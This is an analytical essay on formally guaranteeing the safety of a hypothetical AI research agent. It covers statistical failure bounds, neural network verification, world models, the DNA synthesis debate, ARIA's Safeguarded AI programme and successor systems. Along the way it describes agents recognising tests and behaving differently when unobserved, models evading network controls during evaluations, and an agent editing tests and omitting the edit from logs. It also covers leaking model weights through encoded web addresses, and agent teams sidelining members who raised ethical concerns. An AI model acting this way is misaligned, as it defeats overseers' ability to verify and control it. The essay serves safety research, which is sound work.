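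A realistic test job may need hours of computing, and a person or an automated monitor must check each run for violations. If these checks miss half of the violations, the upper bound on the violation rate doubles. The tests also have to be independent. If the developer generates 300 million jobs from 1,000 templates, and the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the template, the evidence is closer to 1,000 tests than to 300 million. Retraining the agent after a failure produces a different agent, so the earlier tests no longer count towards the bound.

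Finally, the claim needs a definite distribution D, and "the jobs our staff will assign next year" is too vague. *Lumos* (2025) provides a small programming language for describing distributions of prompts. A program written in it draws independent samples, and a standard statistical method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, turns the number of failures into a bound on the failure rate. Anyone with the program can repeat the test. But the bound applies only to the prompts the program generates, so somebody still has to argue that real jobs resemble them.

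### When real jobs differ from the tests

Let P be the distribution of test jobs, Q the distribution of real ones, and F the set of jobs on which the agent fails. (This treats each job as a definite pass or failure, but the bounds below hold for probabilities too.) One measure of how far Q has moved from P is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of jobs:

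> δ = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|, and therefore Q(F) ≤ P(F) + δ.

Another way to limit the shift is to assume that no job is more than K times as likely in use as in the tests:

> Q(x) ≤ K · P(x) for every x, and therefore Q(F) ≤ K · P(F).

Suppose the developer has somehow shown that the agent fails on at most 1 in 100 million test jobs. Small-looking shifts then do a lot of damage to the bound:

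| Shift between tests and use | Bound on the failure rate per run | Most violations to expect in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
| Total variation distance of 0.01 | about 1 in 100 | about 10,000 |
| No job more than 1,000 times likelier | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

If K is 1,000, the developer would need 300 billion clean runs to get back to the original limit. If δ is 0.01, no number of clean runs would be enough, because δ stays in the sum.

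Failure rates close to the total variation bound can occur, even though the bound looks very cautious. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) proves this by taking any distribution and mixing in a share η of some task that the agent fails. The new distribution is at most η away from the old one, and the failure rate on it is at least η. For the research agent, 1% of next year's jobs could use a new tool that it always mishandles.

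A limit on K gives a much better bound but is harder to justify. A job that involves a software library released after the tests could not have appeared in them, so K is infinite. The developer would have to sort jobs into broad kinds and assume that the agent fails equally often on old and new jobs of the same kind. The developer can at least choose the mixture of tests. If half of the test jobs contain a hostile web page, such jobs can become at most twice as common in use, even if every page on the internet becomes hostile. This protects against attacks becoming more common, but not against attacks becoming cleverer.

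### Tests that the agent can recognise

Total variation distance, δ, also measures how easily someone could tell test jobs from real ones. In an even mixture of the two, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + δ)/2. If δ is 0.01, that is 50.5%, barely better than chance. If anyone can reach 75%, δ is at least 0.5. A developer can therefore use a guesser's accuracy to show that its tests are too different from real jobs, but not that they are similar enough, because a better guesser may exist.

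The agent itself may be good at guessing whether an input is a test, because language models can sometimes detect evaluations. An invented company name or an oddly convenient chance to break a rule might be enough of a clue.

Test results are harder to use as evidence if the agent can recognise tests, even though it may still behave exactly as it would in real work. Suppose an agent would commit violations only in jobs it believes are real, and it recognises 90% of the tests. Only a tenth of the clean runs then count as evidence, or 30 million out of 300 million. If it recognises every test, none of the runs count, however many there are. Replaying recorded jobs should make tests harder to recognise, but a recording can't show what would happen next when the agent does something that earlier agents didn't.

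Agents can also misbehave openly in tests, as OpenAI's models did when they got around their network controls during security evaluations. Lesser misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task, is harder to interpret. If the research agent cheated in 0.8% of its test runs, that rate would be 800,000 times the failure budget of 1 in 100 million.

That comparison is not entirely fair, because cheating on a task is not a catastrophe. But some cheating would directly breach the research agent's guarantee. For example, the agent would commit a severe violation if it edited the tests for a later model so that its own work passed, and left the edit out of the change log. At the same rate, the agent would cheat 8,000 times in a year of a million runs. To stay within the budget, at most about one cheat in 800,000 could be a severe violation, and the developer would need evidence that such violations are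 that rare.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Counting failures in randomly drawn tests leaves much of what the developer knows unused. Suppose the agent can leak a model only in jobs that open a certain upload tool, and 1 job in 100,000 opens it. To keep the overall leak rate within 1 in 100 million jobs, the agent can leak in up to 1 in 1,000 of the jobs that open the tool. By testing only those jobs, the developer would need 3,000 runs without a leak instead of 300 million. This works only if leaks are impossible in all other jobs, because the 3,000 tests provide no information about them.

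Importance sampling is a more general version of this idea. Testers draw inputs from a distribution B that contains many more dangerous cases than P does, and then correct for having done so:

The estimated failure rate is the average of f(x) · P(x)/B(x) over the inputs drawn, where f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how likely small transformers are to produce a particular output on inputs drawn from a formally specified distribution, when the output is so rare that random sampling would almost never find it. They tested two groups of methods. In the first, they searched for inputs that cause the rare output and used importance sampling to correct for the search. In the second, they fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolated it to the region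 where the rare output would occur. Both groups of methods outperformed random sampling, and importance sampling gave the better estimates.

Importance sampling requires B to give a nonzero probability to every input on which the agent fails. Even then, if the search rarely reaches the failures, the estimate will usually be far too low, with no sign of the error in the results. This is a serious weakness when failures depend on an obscure trigger. For the research agent, nobody can write down P(x) for a whole job that includes web pages, so the developer would have to use a simplified generator of jobs.

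Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from the prompts they test. Even when a model answers a prompt acceptably, there may have been a small chance of a harmful answer. They estimate this chance for every prompt in a test set and measure how the highest value grows as they add prompts. Suppose the highest value is 10^−16 among 100 prompts, 10^−8 among 1,000 and 10^−4 among 10,000, so that the exponent halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this continues, the worst of 100,000 prompts will have a 1% chance of producing the harmful behaviour, though nobody has observed it yet.

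Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict undesirable behaviour across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. That range would cover the research agent's move from 10,000 trial jobs to a million real ones, which is two orders of magnitude. But the forecast assumes that real prompts come from the same distribution as the tests, and that the worst cases continue the trend. An agent that waits for one rare opening could produce a smooth trend right up to the job in which it acts. The forecast also doesn't provide an upper bound with a known chance of being wrong. It would be most useful as a warning, because a steep trend is a good reason not to start the agent, while a flat one is only mildly reassuring.

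### Proofs about a whole set of inputs

None of these methods covers every input in a set. Robustness certification does, by treating the network as a mathematical object and proving something about it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked with 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks read the positions and speeds of two aircraft and recommend a turn, or report that there is no conflict. The proof method has three steps:

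1. Write the network as a set of equations. Each node adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero.
2. Add the range of inputs to cover, together with the opposite of the desired property. For example, the other aircraft is far away and the network does not report that there is no conflict.
3. Search for numbers that satisfy everything at once. If they exist, they are a counterexample. If they do not, the property holds for every input in the range.

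The third step is hard because every ReLU can be on or off. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues extended a standard method for linear equations so it could break the ReLU rule temporarily, repair it later, and split into cases only when necessary. They proved several properties, including that the network always outputs "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

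Most later tools begin with a calculation that requires less computation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates it with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between −1 and 1. Suppose one layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds them. The result is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A tool that tracks only the range of each value calculates that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so it bounds their sum between −4 and 4. This bound is sound but twice as wide as necessary. The CROWN method gives a tighter bound by tracking how each value depends on the original inputs.

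If the bounds are too wide to settle the question, a complete tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again until it has an answer or runs out of time. α,β-CROWN, which combines these ideas, won the 2025 competition for such tools, where a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The organisers' report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

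Much of the difficulty comes from network size, since the general problem is computationally hard and the tools need a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over two graphics processors. One of their methods saved memory by using simple ranges for part of the calculation. Its bounds differed from the ordinary ones by up to about 6 on a four-layer network and by almost 800 on a six-layer network. The wider bounds were still sound, but they had little practical use. Another method gave exactly the ordinary bounds but reduced peak memory by less.

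A developer can also build a network that is easier to certify. Suppose its design ensures that the winning answer's lead over the runner-up shrinks by at most 1 for each unit of change in the input. If the lead is 0.5, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer, so there is no need to search for one. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach to image classifiers with a billion parameters. Such certified networks have tended to be poor classifiers. On Tiny-ImageNet, a standard collection of small pictures, an earlier network in the same comparison classified 41.2% of the pictures correctly and had a certificate for at most 29.0%.

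Certification now works on networks much larger than 300 nodes, but choosing the input set X is still a problem for the research agent. A certificate that covers small changes to a picture makes sense because an attacker might make those changes. But a hostile web page is not a slightly altered version of a harmless one, and a job that uses a new tool is not close to any earlier job. The developer can define X as every possible web page, but no current tool could certify a large language model over that set.

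### What people have certified about language models

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves bounds on the output of single attention heads, the parts of a language model that decide which earlier words it draws on at each position. Existing tools could bound a head's output but couldn't show how loose the bound was, so a bad result could mean either a weak method or a fragile model. The error of Ataei's bound shrinks with the square of the allowed change to the input, so halving the change cuts the error to about a quarter. On GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads, the bound was tighter than that of CROWN, an existing tool, on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These bounds apply to each head separately and don't yet limit what the whole model writes, even for a model this small.

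*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) covers much larger models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, by fixing the prompt. Its program explores the tree of possible responses, always extending the most likely unfinished one. Suppose it has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 60% and violating ones with 10%. The chance of an acceptable response must then lie between 60% and 90%, because the remaining 30% could be acceptable or violating. These bounds hold no matter when the program stops.

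To meet the research agent's budget on one prompt, the program would have to account for all but a hundred-millionth of the probability. This is feasible for short answers but not for long ones. Even if the model gave each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of 99%, a particular 1,000-token response would have a probability of only about 0.00004, so the program would need to examine an enormous number of responses. Showing that a prompt is risky is easier, since a few likely violating responses may be enough. Wadhwa and colleagues certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method did. To cover many prompts, they sample from a distribution of prompts, so the 3/n limit applies again.

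A bound can also hold for every prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, wanted to keep a chatbot on its topic whatever users typed. They add a small guide model, trained only on text about that topic, which never sees the prompt. The large model L proposes a response y to the prompt x, and the system accepts it only if L doesn't find it too much likelier than the guide G does. After T rejections the system declines to answer. If y has N tokens and k sets how strict the test is, the combined system M satisfies

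> M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y) for every prompt x.

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so the prompt can't affect it. If N is 20, k is 5, T is 1, and the guide gives some response a probability of 10^−60, no prompt can raise the chance of that response above about 10^−30.

This is a worst-case guarantee over all inputs, but it covers one response at a time. Emde and colleagues suggest that a service with ten requests a second, which can tolerate one bad response a year, should aim for a bound of about 10^−9. That bound applies to each bad response separately, so the total probability for 1,000 of them could be 1,000 times higher, and nobody can list every way to write something harmful. The method also works only if harmful responses are unusual by the guide model's standards. An ordinary upload command would be normal for a guide model trained on research code, but it could still leak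 a model, depending on which file it sends and where.

### Two claims that go too far

Majumdar concludes that alignment guarantees must be relative to a distribution, and that a claim which does not specify one is "formally ill-posed". This is right for failure rates, because a statement that the agent fails once in 100 million runs has no definite meaning without a specified distribution.

Worst-case claims need no distribution, and Majumdar accepts that they are well defined. He sets them aside because they tend to be either unattainable or empty when the set of tasks is broad, and because adding one impossible task ruins the score. These are good reasons not to define general intelligence, his main subject, by the worst case, but they are weaker reasons against a safety limit. Emde and colleagues' bound holds for every prompt, and an agent on a computer with no outside connection of any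 kind can't upload a model whatever it reads. One of Majumdar's own theorems connects worst-case claims to claims about averages by showing that, for a finite list of tasks, an agent's worst average score over all distributions equals its score on its worst task.

He also overstates how fragile a distribution-based guarantee is. He writes that arbitrarily small shifts can break it, but his proof uses a shift larger than the tolerated failure rate. If an agent never fails on the original tasks and people tolerate failure on 5% of them, a 1% shift can't breach the limit. A related theorem is more plainly mistaken. It states that a robustness guarantee fails if some change to the tasks leads to harm with any positive probability, even though the guarantee explicitly tolerates some harm. These corrections make little difference for the research agent, because its tolerated failure rate is 1 in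 100 million and a shift only slightly larger than that could be enough to break the guarantee.

Much of the training that developers give language models makes harmful responses less likely without making them impossible. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that if a model could give a harmful response before such training, it still can afterwards. This rules out a guarantee that the probability is exactly zero, but the theorem sets no minimum above zero. Training could reduce the probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10^30 without contradicting the theorem, and that would satisfy a guarantee that tolerates 1 in 100 million.

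Dutt and colleagues go further and state that a filter with a limited number of queries must let through some minimum amount of harm. As worded, this can't be true of every filter, because one that always refuses lets nothing harmful through. Perhaps they mean filters that must pick one of the model's responses. Suppose each response independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful and the filter recognises harm perfectly. With four responses to choose from, it fails only when all four are harmful, a 1 in 10^12 chance. Real filters do much worse because they don't recognise harm perfectly, but this is a practical limit that better filters can shift.

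Dutt and colleagues tested a simple filter on a model with 120 billion parameters. The model gave harmful answers to 24% of adversarial prompts when the filter could query it once, 12% with 16 queries and 9% with 64. They describe this as a plateau above zero, though the rate was still falling between 16 and 64 queries. Both the filter and the measure of harm relied largely on keywords, so the results show that crude filters let many harmful answers through, but not that the rate would stay above zero however many queries were allowed.

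### Stating the claim for the research agent

All three claims about r can be stated formally if a world model defines a severe violation. The worst-case claim over all inputs is the easiest to state because it needs neither D nor X, but it is the hardest to support for a large network. Stating a failure rate formally also requires a program that generates the jobs. The weak point is the connection between those generated jobs and next year's real jobs, whose distribution nobody can define in advance. A drafter can still express that connection as a numerical assumption, such as a limit on K.

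The developer can reduce the amount of testing by dividing the work between the agent and a barrier outside it. Suppose the barrier stops at least 99 of every 100 attempted violations. The agent may then attempt one in 2 million runs and stay within the 0.5%, and six million clean runs would support that, or 60 million with K at 10. The 99% has to hold for the attempts that this agent would make, including clever ones, so drills with clumsy attempts are poor evidence. A proof is better, and it is realistic for a short program such as one that refuses to send any file without two valid signatures. No barrier this simple can tell whether a change log is truthful, so the claim about sabotage still depends on the agent's own behaviour. The clause can read:

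The developer publishes the procedure that generates the test jobs, the number of runs, and every violation or attempted violation. Half of the test jobs contain hostile web pages. The developer assumes that no kind of job is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, that the agent fails no more often on new jobs of a given kind than on tested jobs of that kind, and that it behaves no worse in real jobs than in tests. The chance that any of these assumptions is false counts towards the 0.5% allowed for all assumptions. The agent does not start a new kind of job until the developer has tested that kind. The gateway refuses every outgoing file that lacks two valid signatures, whatever the agent reads or sends, and the developer supports this claim with a proof about the gateway's code.

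## Describing the world the system acts in

The proof shows that the gateway never lets an unsigned file through, but the agent could still send a model out in other forms. To read a web page, the agent has to send out the page's address, and whoever runs the website can record it. If the agent hid 1,000 bytes of a model in each address, a one-terabyte model would take a billion requests. A million runs with 1,000 requests each would leak all of it within the guarantee's year.

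The requests in this example leak information only because a computer outside records them and somebody combines them. A verifier can find the leak only if its world model includes that computer.

### Covering every relevant effect

The Guaranteed Safe AI framework calls for a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allows too many possible outcomes rather than too few. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the model need not describe the whole world. For the limit on leaks, it can leave out the staff's salaries but must include the outside computer's records.

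Allowing too much is called over-approximation. Let P*(s, a) be the true probabilities of what happens next when the agent takes action a in state s, and let m(s, a) be the set of possibilities that the model allows. The model is a sound over-approximation if

> P*(s, a) belongs to m(s, a) for every state s and action a in the operating domain.

If the verifier then proves a limit for everything the model allows, the limit also holds in reality. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be right without predicting the temperature itself. The developer also doesn't need to know what is on every disk when the agent starts, because the proof can cover every starting state that fits what the developer knows.

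Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by listing everything a person might do and checking the specification against each possibility. A commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone could do this soundly for human psychology. For the limit on leaks, the developer can model the two people who sign releases as free to sign or refuse anything. A signed release doesn't breach the limit, so the verifier's result doesn't depend on what would persuade them. But if the limit were "the agent does not manipulate the staff", this model would be useless, because it would include people whom any message could manipulate, and the verifier would reject any agent that writes to them.

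The model also can't allow everyone to do everything. An employee who carries a disk out of the building would cause a leak without any help from the agent, so the developer has to include in the assumptions A that this won't happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, which is no model, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, causal models that experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physics are at level 4. Level 5 is the most demanding, and few useful claims can meet it. "The agent sends at most ten requests per run" might hold in every possible world, but "no model leaks" doesn't, because in some possible world a model could leak through a hidden cable.

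### A world bigger than the model

*Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) gives a general reason to doubt that any model covers the real world. It compares an agent that plays a video game from outside with one that is part of the world it acts in. The player could in principle have a complete model of the game, but the embedded agent can't have one of its world, because that world contains the agent and is bigger than it.

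This matters because many guarantees about learning from data assume that the truth is among the possibilities the learner considers. Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner assumes it lands heads either a third or two-thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two-thirds, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, so the learner will favour one of its two false models by about 2^100 to 1. More tosses won't fix this, because the learner will eventually switch to the other false model and later switch back. A developer who fits a world model to network records could become just as confident in a false one.

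The other difficulty is that the research agent is part of the cluster. The formal framework separates the policy from the world, so that the policy sends actions to the world and receives observations from it. But the agent's weights, memory and monitors are files or programs on machines that it helps run, so it may be able to change things that the model treats as fixed. The developer can partly address this by including those files in the state s, so that the model covers what happens if the agent overwrites them.

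The developer is also in a better position than Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent. It can model the cluster on a separate computer, and it doesn't have to predict its own decisions. The developer loses some of this advantage if the research agent helps write the world model, or reads it and learns what the model omits.

### The worst case over two models

A developer who isn't sure which model is right can require the limit to hold in every model in a set M:

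> φ(π, m) ≤ ε for every m in M.

Suppose the developer doesn't know whether one storage service can reach the internet. The agent can work quickly with the service or slowly without it:

| Plan | Experiments a week | Chance of a leak in the year if the service is isolated | Chance if it can reach the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, with the service | 100 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Slow, without it | 60 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

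If the developer puts the chance of a connection at 5%, the fast plan has an average leak risk of about 0.25%, which is within the 0.5% allowed. In the worst case its risk is 3%, six times the limit, so only the slow plan passes a worst-case test. Choosing the slow plan means running 40 fewer experiments a week, even if the service is in fact isolated. But the guarantee then doesn't depend on the 5% estimate, which may be little more than a guess. If the true figure were above about 14%, the fast plan would exceed the limit on average too. The developer might do better to send an engineer to inspect the service, since that would rule out one of the two models.

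Adding models to M cannot improve the worst case. If M includes a model in which any request causes a leak, the verifier will reject every agent that sends a request.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning built around worst cases. An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, one hypothesis might be that the gateway drops unsigned files and that web pages can contain anything. The true world only has to fit one of these partial descriptions. The agent rates each policy by its lowest expected value across the distributions in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest rating.

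For suitable classes of hypotheses, an agent that learns for long enough does nearly as well as the worst-case value it could have secured by knowing the right hypothesis from the start. This handles the missing true model in a principled way, but it gives the research agent's developer limited assurance. If the right hypothesis is very vague, the value it secures may be very low. The result also requires that mistakes made during learning be recoverable, and nobody can take back a leaked model. Nor has anyone shown that a trained language model chooses its actions by this rule. For now, the theory is more useful as a language for the developer's world model, and Ammann suggests using it that way to combine known odds with uncertainty that has no known odds.

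### The dispute over DNA synthesis

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the most powerful tool people have for controlling very capable AI, because even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make it. Tegmark and Omohundro want a safeguard at every stage. The design program would release only designs that were provably safe for humans, and DNA synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety.

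Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proving a new virus can't harm people would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which had two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one body for a year would take roughly a billion billion times as much simulation, even ignoring the interactions between cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

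Dickson argues more broadly that proofs apply to symbols, which engineers connect to the world only through approximate models. For example, engineers used a formal tool to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail from its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so flawless software would leave the other 80%.

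Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a related objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks a world model only replaces one problem with another, because the developer then has to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather developers ask directly which threats worry them and why each would or wouldn't be a problem. He estimates that the DNA proposal would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

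Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had meant something much simpler, which wouldn't require simulating a body. A biosafety board would sign the sequences it considers safe, and the machine would make only sequences with a valid signature. If anyone tampered with the machine, it would erase its keys. Omohundro's general answer to the critics is that engineers can design systems so that the part that matters for safety is easy to verify, instead of having to verify whatever system they happen to have.

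Dickson is right that the 2023 paper calls for designs that are provably safe for humans. But it also describes "provable contracts", which use secure hardware to check a formal rule before a device acts. The signature scheme is one of these, so his argument about biology doesn't apply to it.

The two sides are mostly right about different specifications. The critics are right that nobody can model bodies, ecosystems and what people do with the product well enough to prove that "nothing this machine makes will harm anyone." The claim that "this machine makes only signed sequences" depends on a small program and a tamper-proof box. It would still be true if the board signed a dangerous sequence by mistake, so even with a proof, much of the risk would depend on the board's judgment.

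One of Dickson's objections also applies to the simpler scheme. A buyer can check a proof about a machine but can't tell from it whether the machine in the room matches the one in the proof. The real machine could have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor. Dickson concludes that such proofs need intensive, continuous physical inspection. This seems right, and inspection is much more practical for one developer's cluster than for every DNA machine in the world.

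Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. This helps only if the modeller has a fair idea of how wrong the model could be. The second is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair answer to Hatfield-Dodds, though his list of threats would make many of the same beliefs explicit with less work. The third is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate enough world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker's model only has to be accurate for one plan that works, while the verifier's has to cover every plan the agent might try.

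Approximate models have made engineering safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, Dalrymple and colleagues note, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. But a misaligned agent, unlike wind or traffic, might look for the cases that the engineers left out.

The framework's monitors and backup system could also step in when events differ from the world model's predictions. Ammann points out that the main system then only has to stay in states from which the backup can recover, so the verifier needs to check only a few steps ahead. This would work for a training job that uses too much computing power, but it does little against a leak. No backup can recover a leaked model, so the monitor would have to detect the problem before the data left.

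### Other agents in the world

A world model for one copy of the research agent has to include the other copies. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour carries over from one agent to a team. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten were consulting jobs, such as helping a bank raise its profits, based on cases where a US federal agency had penalised a company. The other two were software jobs, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In each task, ignoring ethics could improve the business result.

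With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. For the consulting jobs, ethics was measured against the principles Anthropic publishes for its models. Single agents refused more often, which accounted for about 22% of the gap in those jobs. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found a gap.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Managers split the work into narrow tasks, and the agents assigned to them often didn't consider the ethics of the whole. Other agents sometimes dropped those who raised concerns from their emails. In one news job, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it even though it had written a more balanced algorithm.

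A newer model closed the gap in some tasks but not all:

| Task | Team's ethics score compared with a single agent, Opus 4.1 | The same comparison, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The scores run from 0 to 1. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for the GPT models they tested. Großmann cites their study as evidence that aligned parts don't necessarily make an aligned whole, but he notes that such studies don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The results are a good reason not to infer a team's behaviour from tests of one copy, though they don't show that teams are always worse.

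The research agent's limit on false change logs could fail in this way. One copy changes the tests for a later model and expects a second copy to record the change, but the second copy records only its own work. Neither has lied, and each might pass every test alone, but the log omits a change, which is a severe violation. The developer therefore has to test and model the copies together, including how they divide the work.

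### Actions that change the data

The developer will also want to update its world model from experience, and the agent's actions affect what that experience contains. Großmann describes a study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues (2018). Police record more crime where there are more police, and a program that learns from these records then sends even more police to the same place. This feedback can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

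Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the records start with six crimes in the first and four in the second. Each day, a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol sees one crime there. After 100 days, the records show 106 crimes in the first district and four in the second, so the first has 96% of recorded crime. Every entry is true, but the program has learned almost nothing about the second district.

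The same thing could happen on the cluster. If the developer's monitors concentrate on the kinds of jobs where they have already found problems, the records will make other jobs look safer than they are. The agent also writes code that it later reads, so after some months its inputs may come largely from its own earlier work. The developer can model both effects by including the records and the code base in the state s. It can also audit a fixed share of runs at random and estimate failure rates from those runs alone. A patrol that visited a random district every tenth day would have found that the two crime rates were about equal.

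Random audits correct the records but don't stop the agent from changing the world, so a fixed world model tends to become less accurate the longer a capable agent works. This is another reason to limit the guarantee to a short period. The agent may also change what the staff approve of, which affects the specification as well as the world model.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest project that advocates cite as an attempt to build these tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, started it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. An AI "gatekeeper" would check another system's outputs against a world model and a specification. Another aim was to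 build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

Much of that plan has changed. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that the plan changed because frontier AI progressed faster than expected and an international consensus on gatekeepers came to seem less likely. The programme cancelled an £18 million project to develop its own machine learning and moved the money into tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids, although the first-round projects continued. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

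The programme now aims to build an open-source toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents can write mathematical models and machine-checked proofs. Part of the toolkit is a common language for models that combine software, physical processes, neural networks and people's uncertainty about all of them. The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA accepts proposals on a rolling basis from teams that will build security-critical software with proofs of its main security properties. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build.

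Published results are modest so far. A team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of its processes. Neither the thesis nor the programme page reports an AI system operating in the real world with the kind of full guarantee described in the 2024 paper. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call this a failure.

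The change of direction does count in favour of Omohundro's narrower proposal. Ammann's thesis cites an earlier American programme in which verified software components, including seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a helicopter that carries people. Those components are much more like the research agent's gateway than a model of human biology. The thesis also lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in question, which was Dickson's point about the DNA machine.

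### The agent's clause on its surroundings

The research agent needs one clause for work inside the cluster and a stricter one for the web:

> For the closed network, the world model covers every machine, account, storage service and connection in the cluster, and the agent's own weights, memory and monitors. Where the developer does not know how a part behaves, the world model allows everything that part could do. The people who sign releases may sign or refuse anything, but the developer assumes that nobody carries an AI model out by hand. The developer tests copies of the agent together as well as singly, and audits a fixed share of runs, chosen at random. Before the first run and every week afterwards, engineers compare the world model with the real cluster without the agent's help, and any difference suspends the guarantee. For the open web, the world model allows pages to contain anything,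 and allows people or other agents to change them in response to what this agent does. It assumes that outsiders record and combine everything the gateway lets out. The agent requests exactly ten addresses per run, at fixed times, all from a list of one million that it cannot change. It may not post, log in or run programs elsewhere. The guarantee does not cover any other effects beyond the gateway. The chance that either world model is wrong counts towards the 0.5% allowed for all assumptions.

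Choosing one address out of a million conveys about 20 bits of information. Ten choices per run over a million runs come to about 25 megabytes, so a one-terabyte model would be 40,000 times too big to leak this way. The developer would still have to argue that 25 megabytes is too small to hold an imitation of the model that is worth protecting. The rule also limits the agent, which can't follow a new link or use a search engine. If the developer relaxes the rule, more information could leak.

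The developer can state the closed-network clause formally because it can list the parts of the cluster and what each can do. Checking whether the clause is true requires the weekly comparison, which no proof can replace. The developer can also state the open-web clause formally, but only because it covers nothing beyond the gateway. Nobody can yet write a formal claim about the agent's effects on people, markets or other developers' agents that covers everything relevant and still lets a verifier approve a useful agent.

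## Keeping the claim true through self-modification and successors

The research agent helps train the developer's next model, which may well become the next research agent. The guarantee so far covers only one version of the agent. It forbids missing or false entries in the change log for later models, but an agent could log every change truthfully and still produce a successor that leaks models. A successor is any later system that the present one builds, trains or turns itself into, including by rewriting its own code.

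The developer would like the limits to carry over:

> If a system satisfies φ, then every successor of that system satisfies φ.

If agents that satisfy a specification φ create only successors that also satisfy it, then evidence that the first agent satisfies φ covers the whole chain of successors, however long. Most specifications lack this property. For example, an agent can keep every model on the cluster and still train a careless successor that might let one leave. A drafter can fix this by having φ require the system both to stay within its limits and to create no successor that fails φ. The limits then carry over by definition, but the developer has to show that the first agent meets a much more demanding φ.

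### Near-certainty at every step

If each step in the chain preserves φ with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance that φ survives 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, the developer would need a probability of about 99.99% at each step.

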